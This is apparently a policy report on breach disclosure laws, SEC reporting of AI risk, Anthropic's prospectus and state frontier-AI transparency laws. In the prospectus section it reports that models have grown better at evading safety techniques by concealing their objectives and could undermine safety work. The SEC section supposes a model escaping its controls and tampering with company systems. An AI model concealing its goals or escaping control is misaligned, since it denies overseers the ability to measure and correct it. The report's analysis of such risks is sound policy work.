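
Identity theft complaints avoid most of this problem because victims, not companies, file them. But someone who receives a breach notice may check their accounts more carefully and be more likely to complain to the FTC. Studies that use complaints could therefore understate how much the laws help.

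### Identity theft fell a little

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) was the first study of this kind. It used monthly FTC complaints from 2002 to 2009, obtained through a freedom of information request and grouped into six-month periods, which gave 800 observations across the 50 states. By the end of 2009, 45 states had a disclosure law. Adopting one reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1%.

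The estimate changed as the data grew. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that an early version, which covered 2002 to 2007, found a fall of only 2%. A later draft put the fall at 5.7%. The rise from 2% to about 6% is a reason to treat the final figure as approximate.

A 6.1% reduction in identity theft also implies a large effect on the thefts that the laws could prevent. Many thieves get personal details from stolen post, rubbish or relatives, which a breach notice can't stop. Romanosky and colleagues cite surveys and case files suggesting that between 12% and 35% of identity thefts used details that came from companies, though many victims didn't know the source. If the true share was 30%, the laws would have had to prevent about a fifth of those thefts to reduce the total by 6.1%. This is possible if many people froze their credit and companies also improved their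 security, but it is a lot to expect from notification letters alone.

Vaaler and Greenwood repeated the analysis with annual FTC data and found a similar fall of about 5% for 2005 to 2010. For 2005 to 2019, their estimate shrank to about 3% and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the laws had done little in the long run to reduce the misuse of data.

However, their figures don't rule out a lasting benefit. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from an 8% fall to a 2% rise, which includes the 6.1% fall in the earlier study. When they estimated the effect on the number of identity thefts separately for each year after adoption, the fall grew from 9% in the first year to 22% in the fourth. Beyond the tenth year it was about 36%, but that estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant, partly because few states without a law remained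 for comparison. Complaints may have started falling shortly before the laws took effect, though, so the laws may not have caused all of the decline.

### Two opposite answers on breaches

Fewer identity thefts could mean that people protected themselves after a breach, or that companies suffered fewer breaches. To separate these explanations, Vaaler and Greenwood counted breaches recorded in the 50 states and Washington, DC, from 2005 to 2019. They used records from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit that gathers reports from government agencies and the media.

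After a state adopted a law, recorded breaches fell by about 4% and the number of exposed records rose by about 16%, but neither change was statistically significant. Vaaler and Greenwood also found no significant fall when they looked separately at hacks, employee errors, healthcare breaches or companies outside the S&P 500. To limit the reporting problem, they repeated the analysis without the breach records that came from state attorneys general and got the same result.

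They describe these results as precise estimates of no effect, which is too strong. The confidence interval for the number of breaches runs from a 24% fall to a 21% rise. For exposed records, it runs from a fall of about 70% to a more than fourfold rise. They also tested whether any effect was too small to matter, but set the threshold at 36% of a standard deviation. Exposed records vary so much between states and years that even an 80% fall would have counted as too small to matter.

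Comparisons with states that already had laws made the estimate for exposed records less reliable. If early laws became more effective over time, a late adopter could look worse than an early adopter even if its own law worked. Only about 15% of the estimate's weight came from comparing adopting states with states that had no law yet. Those comparisons alone imply a 78% fall in exposed records, but that figure is also very uncertain because a single enormous breach can dominate a state's total. Vaaler and Greenwood also used a newer method designed for laws adopted at different times and found no clear fall.

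Kim, Wang and Wu reached the opposite conclusion in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (*MIS Quarterly*, 2024). They compared individual companies as notification laws took effect in different states and found that breaches fell significantly. The fall was larger at companies that relied on sensitive customer data, operated under stricter privacy rules or held more digital and other intangible assets. Companies subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

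The two studies differ in what they compare. Vaaler and Greenwood added up breaches by state, so a large improvement at some companies could barely change the total. Suppose a state records 100 breaches a year, 30 of them at companies that hold a lot of sensitive data. A law cuts breaches at those companies by 30%, to 21, but better reporting raises the recorded number at other companies by 10%, from 70 to 77. The state's total falls only to 98, although the law prevented nine of the breaches that matter most. A study of individual companies would be more likely to detect that improvement.

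The samples probably differ too. Kim and colleagues used information on executives and internal controls, which is much easier to find for listed companies than for the small businesses, hospitals and schools that make up much of the Clearinghouse's list. Large listed companies have more to lose from bad publicity and more money to spend on security. The results may not conflict even without these differences, because Vaaler and Greenwood's data are compatible with a fall of up to 24%.

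The reporting problem makes the finding of fewer breaches more convincing. A notification law should increase the number of breaches that researchers can see, so if the recorded number fell, the true number probably fell too. The recorded number could also have fallen because companies stopped looking for breaches that they would have to announce, but this is less likely, because a company that wanted to stay ignorant would have little reason to hire IT executives and repair its controls.

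### Newer software, but not by much

Breach counts depend partly on luck and on who reports what. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, observed companies' security directly by calculating the age of their web server software. Web servers usually send the name and version of their software to visitors, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, saved these details. The data covered 213,810 companies between 2000 and 2018.

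Companies with older software were more likely to be hacked. For a typical healthcare company with a busy website in 2017, the predicted chance of a publicised hack within the year was about 1.0% with month-old software and 1.4% with year-old software. This doesn't prove that the old software caused the hacks, because a company that neglects its server may neglect other defences.

Murciano-Goroff measured the effect of California's law using only a small part of the data, which covered local businesses such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes from 2000 to 2005 and left out the states that border California. A large company in another state could easily have Californian customers, so it would make a poor comparison.

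The timing of the law also helped, because it had little to do with how well private companies were protecting their own servers. Hackers had broken into a state data centre that held information about Californian legislators, and its managers waited two months to tell the people affected. The legislature then passed the law with no votes against it.

The law caused Californian companies to use server software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been. By another of the paper's estimates, the software was about ten days newer. Companies with the most popular websites moved to software about a month newer.

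These changes are small. Even if older software did cause the hacks, the link between software age and hacking in the same study suggests that software 2.8% newer would reduce the odds of being hacked by only about 0.5%. But updating a server is only one way to improve security. A company that responded to the law by training its staff or deleting old customer records would not appear any safer in these data.

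Companies seem to respond more when a law rewards a particular precaution. Murciano-Goroff cites research by Miller and Tucker that found hospitals encrypted more of their data in states with breach notification laws. Many of these laws excuse a company from notifying anyone if the stolen data was encrypted, so a hospital that encrypts its records can avoid the cost and embarrassment of a notice. By contrast, a restaurant that updates its server only makes a breach slightly less likely.

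Investors also seem to have thought that companies became safer. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* (Ashraf and Sunder, 2023) found that companies' cost of equity, the yearly return investors require for holding their shares, fell on average after states passed the laws. This return falls when investors see less risk. Ashraf and Sunder argue that the laws pushed managers to take real steps against cyber risk, so a rule written for consumers also benefited shareholders. But investors may have felt safer because they expected to hear about breaches sooner. The executive appointments and repaired controls that Kim and colleagues found make Ashraf and Sunder's explanation more plausible.

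### Customers rarely leave

Supporters of breach notification expected much of the pressure on companies to come from customers, who could take their business elsewhere after a breach. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this with 20 weeks of sales from 302 stores of a large US retailer and found no evidence that revenue fell after the retailer disclosed a large breach.

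Some older evidence supports the same conclusion. Romanosky and colleagues describe a study by Ko and Dorantes that followed companies for four quarters after a security breach. The breached companies performed worse overall than others, but their sales grew faster.

Customers may react to a breach without leaving the retailer. Strahilevitz and Liu, whose work Kesari mentions, found that shoppers paid with cash more often and put off some purchases after a local breach announcement. Paying cash protects the shopper but costs the retailer very little.

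One retailer can't represent every industry. A bank or an online dating service might lose more customers after a breach than a shop that people visit for its prices or location. Managers may also spend on security because they fear losing customers, even if the fear is exaggerated. But if they see that sales hold up after breaches, that fear should weaken, and notification laws would then depend more on regulators and courts to be effective.

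### Which provisions seem to matter

Kesari used the differences between state laws to estimate the effect of individual provisions on identity theft reports between 2000 and 2020.

The method, called synthetic control, is related to difference-in-differences but builds a better comparison group. It compares each state that adopts a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft followed the same path before adoption. If a mix of 60% of one state and 40% of another closely matched Massachusetts before its law, identity theft in that mix afterwards estimates what would have happened in Massachusetts without the law. Kesari then averaged the gaps between the adopting states and their mixes.

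| Provision | Change in reports per 100,000 residents | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|
| Basic notice to affected people | −4.50 | −5.6% |
| Notice to the attorney general or another state regulator | −10.67 | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −10.43 | −7.7% |
| Fixed deadline for telling consumers | −7.88 | −9.3% |
| Notice required if the encryption key may also have been stolen | −15.65 | −11.5% |
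| Right of victims to sue | −3.66 | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +5.15 | +4.9% |

The estimate for basic notice is close to the 6.1% that Romanosky and colleagues found, even though the method and period differ. Notice to regulators and credit agencies appears to have a larger effect, which Kesari attributes to these bodies having more expertise and resources than an ordinary consumer. For example, a credit agency can offer people a freeze that stops thieves from opening accounts in their names.

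The increase in the last row is harder to explain. People who receive many notices about harmless breaches may start to ignore all notices, including those about harmful breaches. Extra notices might also prompt people to report thefts they would otherwise have missed, although Kesari sees no strong evidence for this.

These figures are less exact than they look. Kesari's summary of the results gives no standard errors, and the figures are averages across states whose results differed widely. Identity theft reports appeared to rise in Maryland, Louisiana and South Carolina after those states gave victims a right to sue. Laws also tend to contain several provisions, so the estimated effect of one may include part of the effect of another.

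An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff, with data up to 2015, partly agrees with Kesari's results. According to Kesari, they also found less identity theft where companies had to notify regulators and credit agencies, and where victims could sue. But they found more identity theft where laws set deadlines or contained encryption rules, the opposite of Kesari's results. The estimates for notifying regulators and credit agencies are therefore more credible than those for deadlines and encryption, even though the encryption figure is the largest in the table.

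Buckman, Hashim and colleagues (2019), in *Fool Me Twice?*, ranked the provisions differently. They followed 4,622 organisations that had already suffered a breach and counted their further breaches up to 2016. A right to sue reduced repeat breaches by up to 50%, while a requirement to notify the state attorney general had no significant effect.

The 50% figure is weakly supported. Buckman and colleagues compared an estimated reduction of 0.054 breaches a year per organisation with 0.108, their model's prediction for an organisation in a state with none of the provisions. The average in their data was 0.036, less than the estimated reduction. Their main model also had no year effects, so a nationwide decline in repeat breaches could appear as an effect of the laws. When they added a time trend, the reduction shrank to 0.039 and was only just statistically significant.

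Their result for regulators is too imprecise to contradict Kesari's. The confidence interval runs from 0.08 fewer breaches a year to 0.17 more, so it includes a fall larger than the average. Vaaler and Greenwood's estimates don't settle the disagreement either. They found no significant fall in breaches under laws that required notice to the attorney general or allowed lawsuits, but the interval for lawsuits runs from a 42% fall to more than a doubling.

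The rankings could also differ because the studies measure different things. A regulator or credit agency that hears about a breach quickly can help protect the victims, which would reduce identity theft even if the company's security stayed the same. A lawsuit mostly affects the company and gives it a reason to prevent the next breach. So notice to a regulator has the best support of any provision, but mainly as a way to limit harm after a breach. The evidence that lawsuits improve companies' conduct is weaker, since it depends largely on one working paper.

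The effect of lawsuits probably depends on what victims can win. Most states that allow these suits let victims recover only their actual losses, and courts often dismiss claims based on anxiety about future fraud. California's newer privacy law instead sets damages of at least $100 per record, so a breach of 100,000 records could cost a company $10 million even if no one proves a loss. Kesari's estimate excludes California's provision because it was too recent, so it covers only the weaker kind of lawsuit.

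Even less evidence supports public registers of breaches. Kesari lists six states, including California and Washington, where the attorney general posts breach notices online, but none of these studies measures the effect of the posting itself. Vaaler and Greenwood suspect that the laws failed partly because the public couldn't easily find or compare the information. They propose a federal body to set common standards and publish the data in an accessible form.

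Registers have worked better in other fields. Romanosky and colleagues describe the US Toxic Release Inventory, which makes companies report how much of each pollutant they release. After the first figures came out, the companies whose share prices fell most went on to cut their emissions most. When restaurants had to disclose their hygiene ratings, inspection scores rose and fewer people got food poisoning. In both cases, the public could compare businesses on the same measure. Companies are harder to compare on a breach register because, as with incident filings, a company may have few entries only because it failed to detect intrusions.

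## AI risk in securities filings

The SEC has no equivalent of Item 1C or Item 1.05 for AI. Listed companies must disclose material AI risks under the general rules on risk factors, as they did with cyber risks before 2023. Each company decides whether AI is a material risk and how much to write about it. Most of these companies are deployers, which use AI in their own products or operations, and only a few train frontier models.

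### How many companies warn about AI

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot" (*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, 2025).

| Reporting year | Companies that mentioned AI | Average AI sentences in their reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13.0% | 5.0 |
| 2021 | 17.1% | 6.0 |
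| 2022 | 18.9% | 6.3 |
| 2023 | 34.9% | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 50.6% | 9.3 |

Mentions in the risk factors grew faster. The share of companies mentioning AI there rose from 4% in 2020 to about 6% in 2022 and 43% in 2024. The AI software firm Arize AI found that 56% of the Fortune 500 named AI as a risk in their 2024 reports, while the law firm Alston & Bird put the figure at 46% for the Fortune 100. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a US non-profit, cites both counts. The very largest companies are unlikely to worry less about AI, so the law firm probably used a stricter definition or slightly older reports. All of these shares have probably risen since.

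Mentioning AI in risk factors is only a weak sign that a company's own use of AI is risky. In 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the description of their business. These were about 60% of the companies that mentioned it as a risk. Banks and property companies, for example, mentioned AI much more often as a risk than as part of their business. Many of the companies that mentioned AI only as a risk may have been thinking of competitors' AI, hackers' AI or new laws.

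The keyword search was accurate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues checked 385 matches by hand, and only two had nothing to do with AI. But a sentence about AI in the risk factors doesn't always describe a risk. They read 495 such sentences closely and discarded 51 as headings or vague remarks such as "we use AI".

### What the warnings contain

The close reading covered 50 companies' reports for 2024. The companies were the ten largest US technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had mentioned AI as a risk for the first time that year without describing it as part of their business.

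Legal risks came up most often, followed by competition. Companies worried about the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act, lawsuits over intellectual property, and rivals adopting AI faster. Risks to society came third, and most of these involved criminals using AI for hacking or fraud. The energy technology company Baker Hughes, for instance, expected attackers with AI tools to strike more often and do more damage.

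This ranking is more reliable than the averages behind it. The 20 companies that were new to AI risk supplied about 109 sentences, or between five and six each, yet their published average for legal risk alone is nine. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues may have counted a sentence several times if it raised several legal points.

None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, or job losses or environmental damage caused by AI. The random sample of 20 companies is too small to show that other companies never mention these subjects. If 14% of companies discussed one of them, a sample of that size would miss it about one time in 20. Silence about dangerous capabilities is reasonable for most companies that only use AI. A landlord with a chatbot, for example, has none to report. It is harder to excuse among the ten largest technology companies, which included Alphabet and Meta, because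 those two train frontier models.

The technology companies tended to attribute AI's dangers to others and rarely discussed how their own systems might cause harm. Meta, for example, warned that it might lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" who use its technology. Cognizant, an IT services company, warned more concretely that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias takes significant investment and could reduce its profit margins, but most of its competitors could have given the same warning.

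Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say boilerplate is common in all three groups, but they didn't measure it, so they don't report what share of companies wrote something specific to themselves. Strauss and colleagues also call the warnings superficial, but they cite this same study, so their view adds little independent support. SEC staff have repeatedly written to companies asking for more detail about AI, which is better evidence, although the staff presumably chose companies whose reports seemed to lack detail. Applying Haapamäki and Sihvonen's specificity measure to AI warnings would allow a direct comparison with cyber statements.

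Only 43% of companies mention AI in their reports, so a mention may still be somewhat informative. Cyber risk warnings became much less informative once nearly every company included one.

### Form 8-K filings about AI

Annual reports are written months after most events, so Strauss and colleagues also looked at Form 8-K filings. They collected 7,856 related to AI, from 1,741 companies, filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all concerned commercial matters, such as licensing deals, partnerships, computing contracts and financial results, and few discussed safety or safeguards.

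Strauss and colleagues used a small language model to classify the tone of the filings. It labelled 4,952 as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral, and they couldn't extract the text of the remaining 416. About two thirds of the classified filings were positive, but this is limited evidence about safety because a filing's tone is different from its subject. For example, a filing about disappointing sales of an AI product is negative but has nothing to do with safety. Companies also tend to sound cheerful in all their announcements, and Strauss and colleagues did not compare these filings with ones that don't mention AI. They also don't report how many filings described an AI failure, which would be more useful than the tone counts.

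As with cyber incidents, even that number couldn't show whether companies were withholding other failures or had few worth reporting.

The largest technology companies made less than 1% of the filings in the dataset: Amazon made 14, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet nine. A $500 million AI contract could transform a small company but would hardly affect one worth $3 trillion, so the largest companies have few individual events to announce. Strauss and colleagues conclude that an annual AI section would reveal more about them than incident reports would.

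### A proposal to copy the cyber rule

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to treat AI much as it treated cybersecurity, beginning with guidance and adding binding requirements:

- SEC staff would explain how existing rules apply to AI and give examples of material incidents, such as a major outage, a systematic model failure or the loss of another company's model that a product depends on.
- Form 8-K would have an item for AI incidents, modelled on Item 1.05.
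- Form 10-K would have an AI section covering how the company uses AI, who oversees it, how the company tests and monitors it, and which suppliers it relies on. Standard digital tags would make the answers easier to compare.
- The SEC would keep bringing cases against companies that exaggerate or lie about their AI.

The guidance would also suggest internal warning signs that should make a company consider filing. A lender might watch for a sudden change in its loan approval rate, and a chatbot company might track how often users get past its safeguards. A company that saw a warning sign would still have to judge whether the event was material.

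This addition is sensible because it addresses a weakness of Item 1.05. A company that has agreed in advance to investigate whenever a particular number changes sharply has less room to put off deciding. But the company would choose its own numbers and thresholds, and outsiders wouldn't see them.

Strauss and colleagues base the proposal on their view that the cyber rule, together with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked". The evidence only partly supports this. Companies that file under Item 1.05 do so quickly, and Item 1C added new subjects to annual reports. But no known enforcement case has used Item 1.05, and the length and detail of the annual statements barely reflect companies' past attacks. State breach notification laws, which work differently, provide better evidence that disclosure duties led companies to improve their security.

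### Dangers that shareholders don't bear

The proposal covers AI's effects on a company's business rather than a model's capabilities. Strauss and colleagues prefer this approach to rules based on technical thresholds because investors, courts and boards already understand it.

Securities disclosure suits companies that deploy AI well, but frontier developers less well. If a bank's faulty model misprices thousands of loans, the bank loses money and its shareholders want to know. But suppose a frontier developer finds during testing that an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it delays the release by two weeks to add safeguards. The developer would probably have nothing to file, because no customer has lost service and the company has lost little money, even though governments would very much want to know what it found.

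The probability and magnitude test from *Basic v. Levinson* can in principle account for unlikely disasters, but it considers only what matters to investors, and shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $1 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value, which the company could plausibly judge immaterial. As the possible catastrophe grows, more of the damage falls on people other than shareholders.

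### The SEC's preference for existing rules

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee took up AI disclosure in December 2025. At its 4 December meeting, SEC chair Paul Atkins declined to require specific disclosures about AI risks, according to SIFMA. He argued that the SEC shouldn't write rules for individual topics when its general rules already bring out material information. The committee has made a proposal on AI disclosure, but it never became an SEC rule, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

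There is a reasonable case for Atkins's view. AI usually hurts a company through events the company must already disclose if material, such as a lawsuit, a lost customer or a hack. A compulsory AI section would also make thousands of companies write about AI even though it hardly affects them, and many would probably copy their competitors.

However, the SEC gave up on the same approach to cybersecurity after twelve years, and the AI warnings so far look much like the cyber warnings from that period. Strauss and colleagues use the cyber rule as a precedent for AI. The five financial trade associations that want the cyber rule rescinded argue instead, in a letter published by SIFMA, that if AI doesn't need its own disclosure item, neither does cybersecurity. Neither precedent shows which approach informs investors better.

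The SEC has been more active against exaggerated AI claims, often called AI washing. Its previous chair, Gary Gensler, repeatedly warned companies about them. In 2024 SEC staff asked companies to define what they mean by AI and to back up their claims. In 2025 the agency charged Presto Automation, which sells technology to restaurants, over misleading statements about its AI product, one of several cases that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe. The SEC is still pursuing the issue under new leadership. In October 2026 its enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors, EconoTimes reports. SEC lawyers are also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

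Investors have also filed securities class actions over misleading AI statements. Strauss and colleagues cite seven in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025. They call this growth nearly exponential, but three counts, one of them for an incomplete year, are weak support for that. They also treat the lawsuits as evidence that companies disclose too little about AI risk. Some of the suits concern hidden risks, but investors can also sue a company for overstating how well its product works.

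Fraud cases of either kind mostly punish companies for misleading statements. They give companies a reason to be careful about what they claim, but much less reason to disclose a danger they have never mentioned.

### Developers that stay private

When Strauss and colleagues wrote their brief in October 2025, an AI section in Form 10-K would not have applied to OpenAI or Anthropic. Both were privately held, so they didn't have to file annual reports or Form 8-K, though fraud law still applied to them.

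Companies used to find it harder to grow so large while private. Until 2012, having 500 shareholders of record could force a company to start reporting publicly. The JOBS Act raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests for wealth or income. Employees who receive shares as pay no longer count toward it. An investment vehicle that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder, so 3,000 people investing through 30 such vehicles could count as only 30 shareholders.

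Strauss and colleagues would count the individual investors in these vehicles and narrow the exemption for employees. They also suggest requiring a company to report once it has raised a set amount privately, for example $1 billion over its lifetime. This would cover the leading AI developers, but also many large private companies that have nothing to do with AI, so Congress and the SEC would have to judge it as a general reform.

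The gap has since narrowed without any change in the law. SpaceX, which has its own AI division, went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic must now file annual reports, including Item 1C, and report material cyber incidents under Item 1.05. Developers that stay private still have neither duty.

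Item 1.05 already covers some AI incidents. If hackers stole the files that make up one of Anthropic's models, that would be an ordinary cyber incident. A model that escaped its controls and tampered with the company's systems might also qualify, because the SEC's definition refers to an "unauthorized occurrence" and doesn't require a human attacker. Discovering a dangerous capability during testing would not qualify, because nothing would have happened to the company's systems or data.

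### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, is so far an unusually detailed example of what the general rules can lead a frontier developer to disclose. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft, but the public version did not come out until 26 October.

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, has 50,400 words, so length is a poor guide to how dangerous a product is. Companies going public have a strong reason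 to list every risk, because US law lets investors sue over a misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. It also warned that AI might progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate new models and make them safe. None of the 50 companies in the earlier study had mentioned these dangerous capabilities.

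Some passages in Anthropic's S-1 describe present conditions as well as future risks. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. As a result, its ability to measure whether the models behave as their developers intend, known as alignment, "may decline". It added that its models do a growing share of its programming and safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models.

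Very few other companies could truthfully make those statements, so they are not boilerplate. They also concern how reliable the company's own safety tests are, which an investor couldn't learn from a general warning about AI. But the passages Nolan quotes give no figures for how often the models concealed something or how much worse the measurements had become, which an investor would still want to know.

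The quoted passages on incidents are vaguer. Anthropic noted that criminals had "already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with AI, without saying whose models they used. Ortutay points out that a month earlier the company had announced that it had blocked attempts to use its own models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Unisys's penalty for describing real intrusions as hypothetical is a good reason for AI developers to keep such warnings up to date.

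Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company would then bear part of the cost, and victims would bear whatever exceeded its resources. The prospectus includes this warning because uninsured losses threaten shareholders, but it matters at least as much to everyone else.

Reviewers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing played down the danger, mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated misaligned AI mostly as an ordinary business problem. They were judging it by different standards. The warnings are extreme compared with those of other companies, but mild given that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance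 of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan.

### What investors made of it

Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price and were still up about 14% that afternoon, according to CBS News. These gains don't show that investors ignored the prospectus's warnings. The prospectus had been public for more than three weeks, so the offer price could already reflect the warnings. Amodei and others had also described the same dangers for years, so investors had little to learn from the risk section, even if they took it seriously. An event study can't measure the prospectus's effect on the share price either, because the shares weren't trading before it appeared.

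When information that a company withheld comes out, the share price reaction can show how much investors had been missing. Amir, Levi and Livne found this when outsiders exposed cyberattacks that companies had withheld. Strauss and colleagues argue that share prices can't reveal inadequate disclosure at all, because they reflect only information that the market already has, but this is true only while the information stays hidden. Researchers could study the same price reactions for listed AI developers and deployers whose AI failures were first revealed by journalists, regulators or lawsuits.

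## What frontier developers disclose about capabilities and safeguards

State laws on frontier AI address harm to the public rather than shareholders' losses. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. A developer that finds a dangerous capability during testing may therefore have results to publish under California law even if it has nothing to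 file with the SEC.

### Who must publish what

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every company that trains such a model must publish a report when it releases the model, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Smaller companies don't have to, so their reports can contain almost no safety information.

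These large developers must also publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the use of outside assessors. They must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

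California lets each developer choose its own thresholds and tests, and fines it for not following them. Item 1C has no equivalent, because it only requires a company to describe what it does. But California's approach also gives developers a reason to promise little. For example, one framework might commit a company to three named biology tests before every release, and to a delay if the model scores above 60% on any of them, while another promises only "appropriate evaluations" and "proportionate safeguards". The first company could easily break its framework in a busy month, but the second company's promises are too vague to break easily.

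Developers also don't have to publish a model report until they release the model. If a developer only uses a model internally, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, so the public may learn nothing about a company's most capable model until customers can buy it.

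New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase California's law lacks. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write rules and consider requiring further publication, so New York could require more disclosure without passing another law.

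The New York law does not cover companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). For example, a hospital that relies on a frontier model for diagnosis would not have to publish anything under it.

The European Union relies more on reports to its regulator than on public documents. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter give their framework and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce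 the risk.

| Law | What the public sees | What goes to the government in confidence | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Framework and model reports | Summaries of risk from internal use | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Framework "in detail" and model reports | Summaries of risk from internal use | New state office and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
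| Illinois SB 315, framework and audits from January 2028 | Framework, model reports and a redacted audit report | Summaries of risk from internal use | Yearly independent auditor and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Summaries, where necessary | Framework and model reports | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

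For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million American fine is 0.01% of a year's sales, while the EU's maximum fine is $300 million. The American fines alone are too small to deter a large developer. They would matter mostly because of the publicity and what a lawsuit forced the company to reveal.

All three states let developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted original for five years. SB 53 doesn't require them to show the original to anyone. The first version of the RAISE Act required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to two state authorities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption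 Debate* (2025).

SB 53 also gives no agency the job of checking whether developers follow their frameworks. The attorney general can sue, but would first need a reason to suspect something, most likely a report from an employee. The law protects staff who manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger or a violation. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on the company's response.

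### Audits that legislators dropped and then restored

California and New York both considered a stronger check, outside audits, but dropped it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 required yearly audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law doesn't require them. New York's first version also required audits, with a published summary, but the amended version doesn't. New York also cut its maximum penalties, which were $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones in the original bill, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

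The Illinois General Assembly brought back audits in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a significant change from self-reported compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can read everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read this material on the premises and without taking notes.

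The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. It must also describe its methods and disclose its staff's conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state normally gets the redacted copy too, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the full text.

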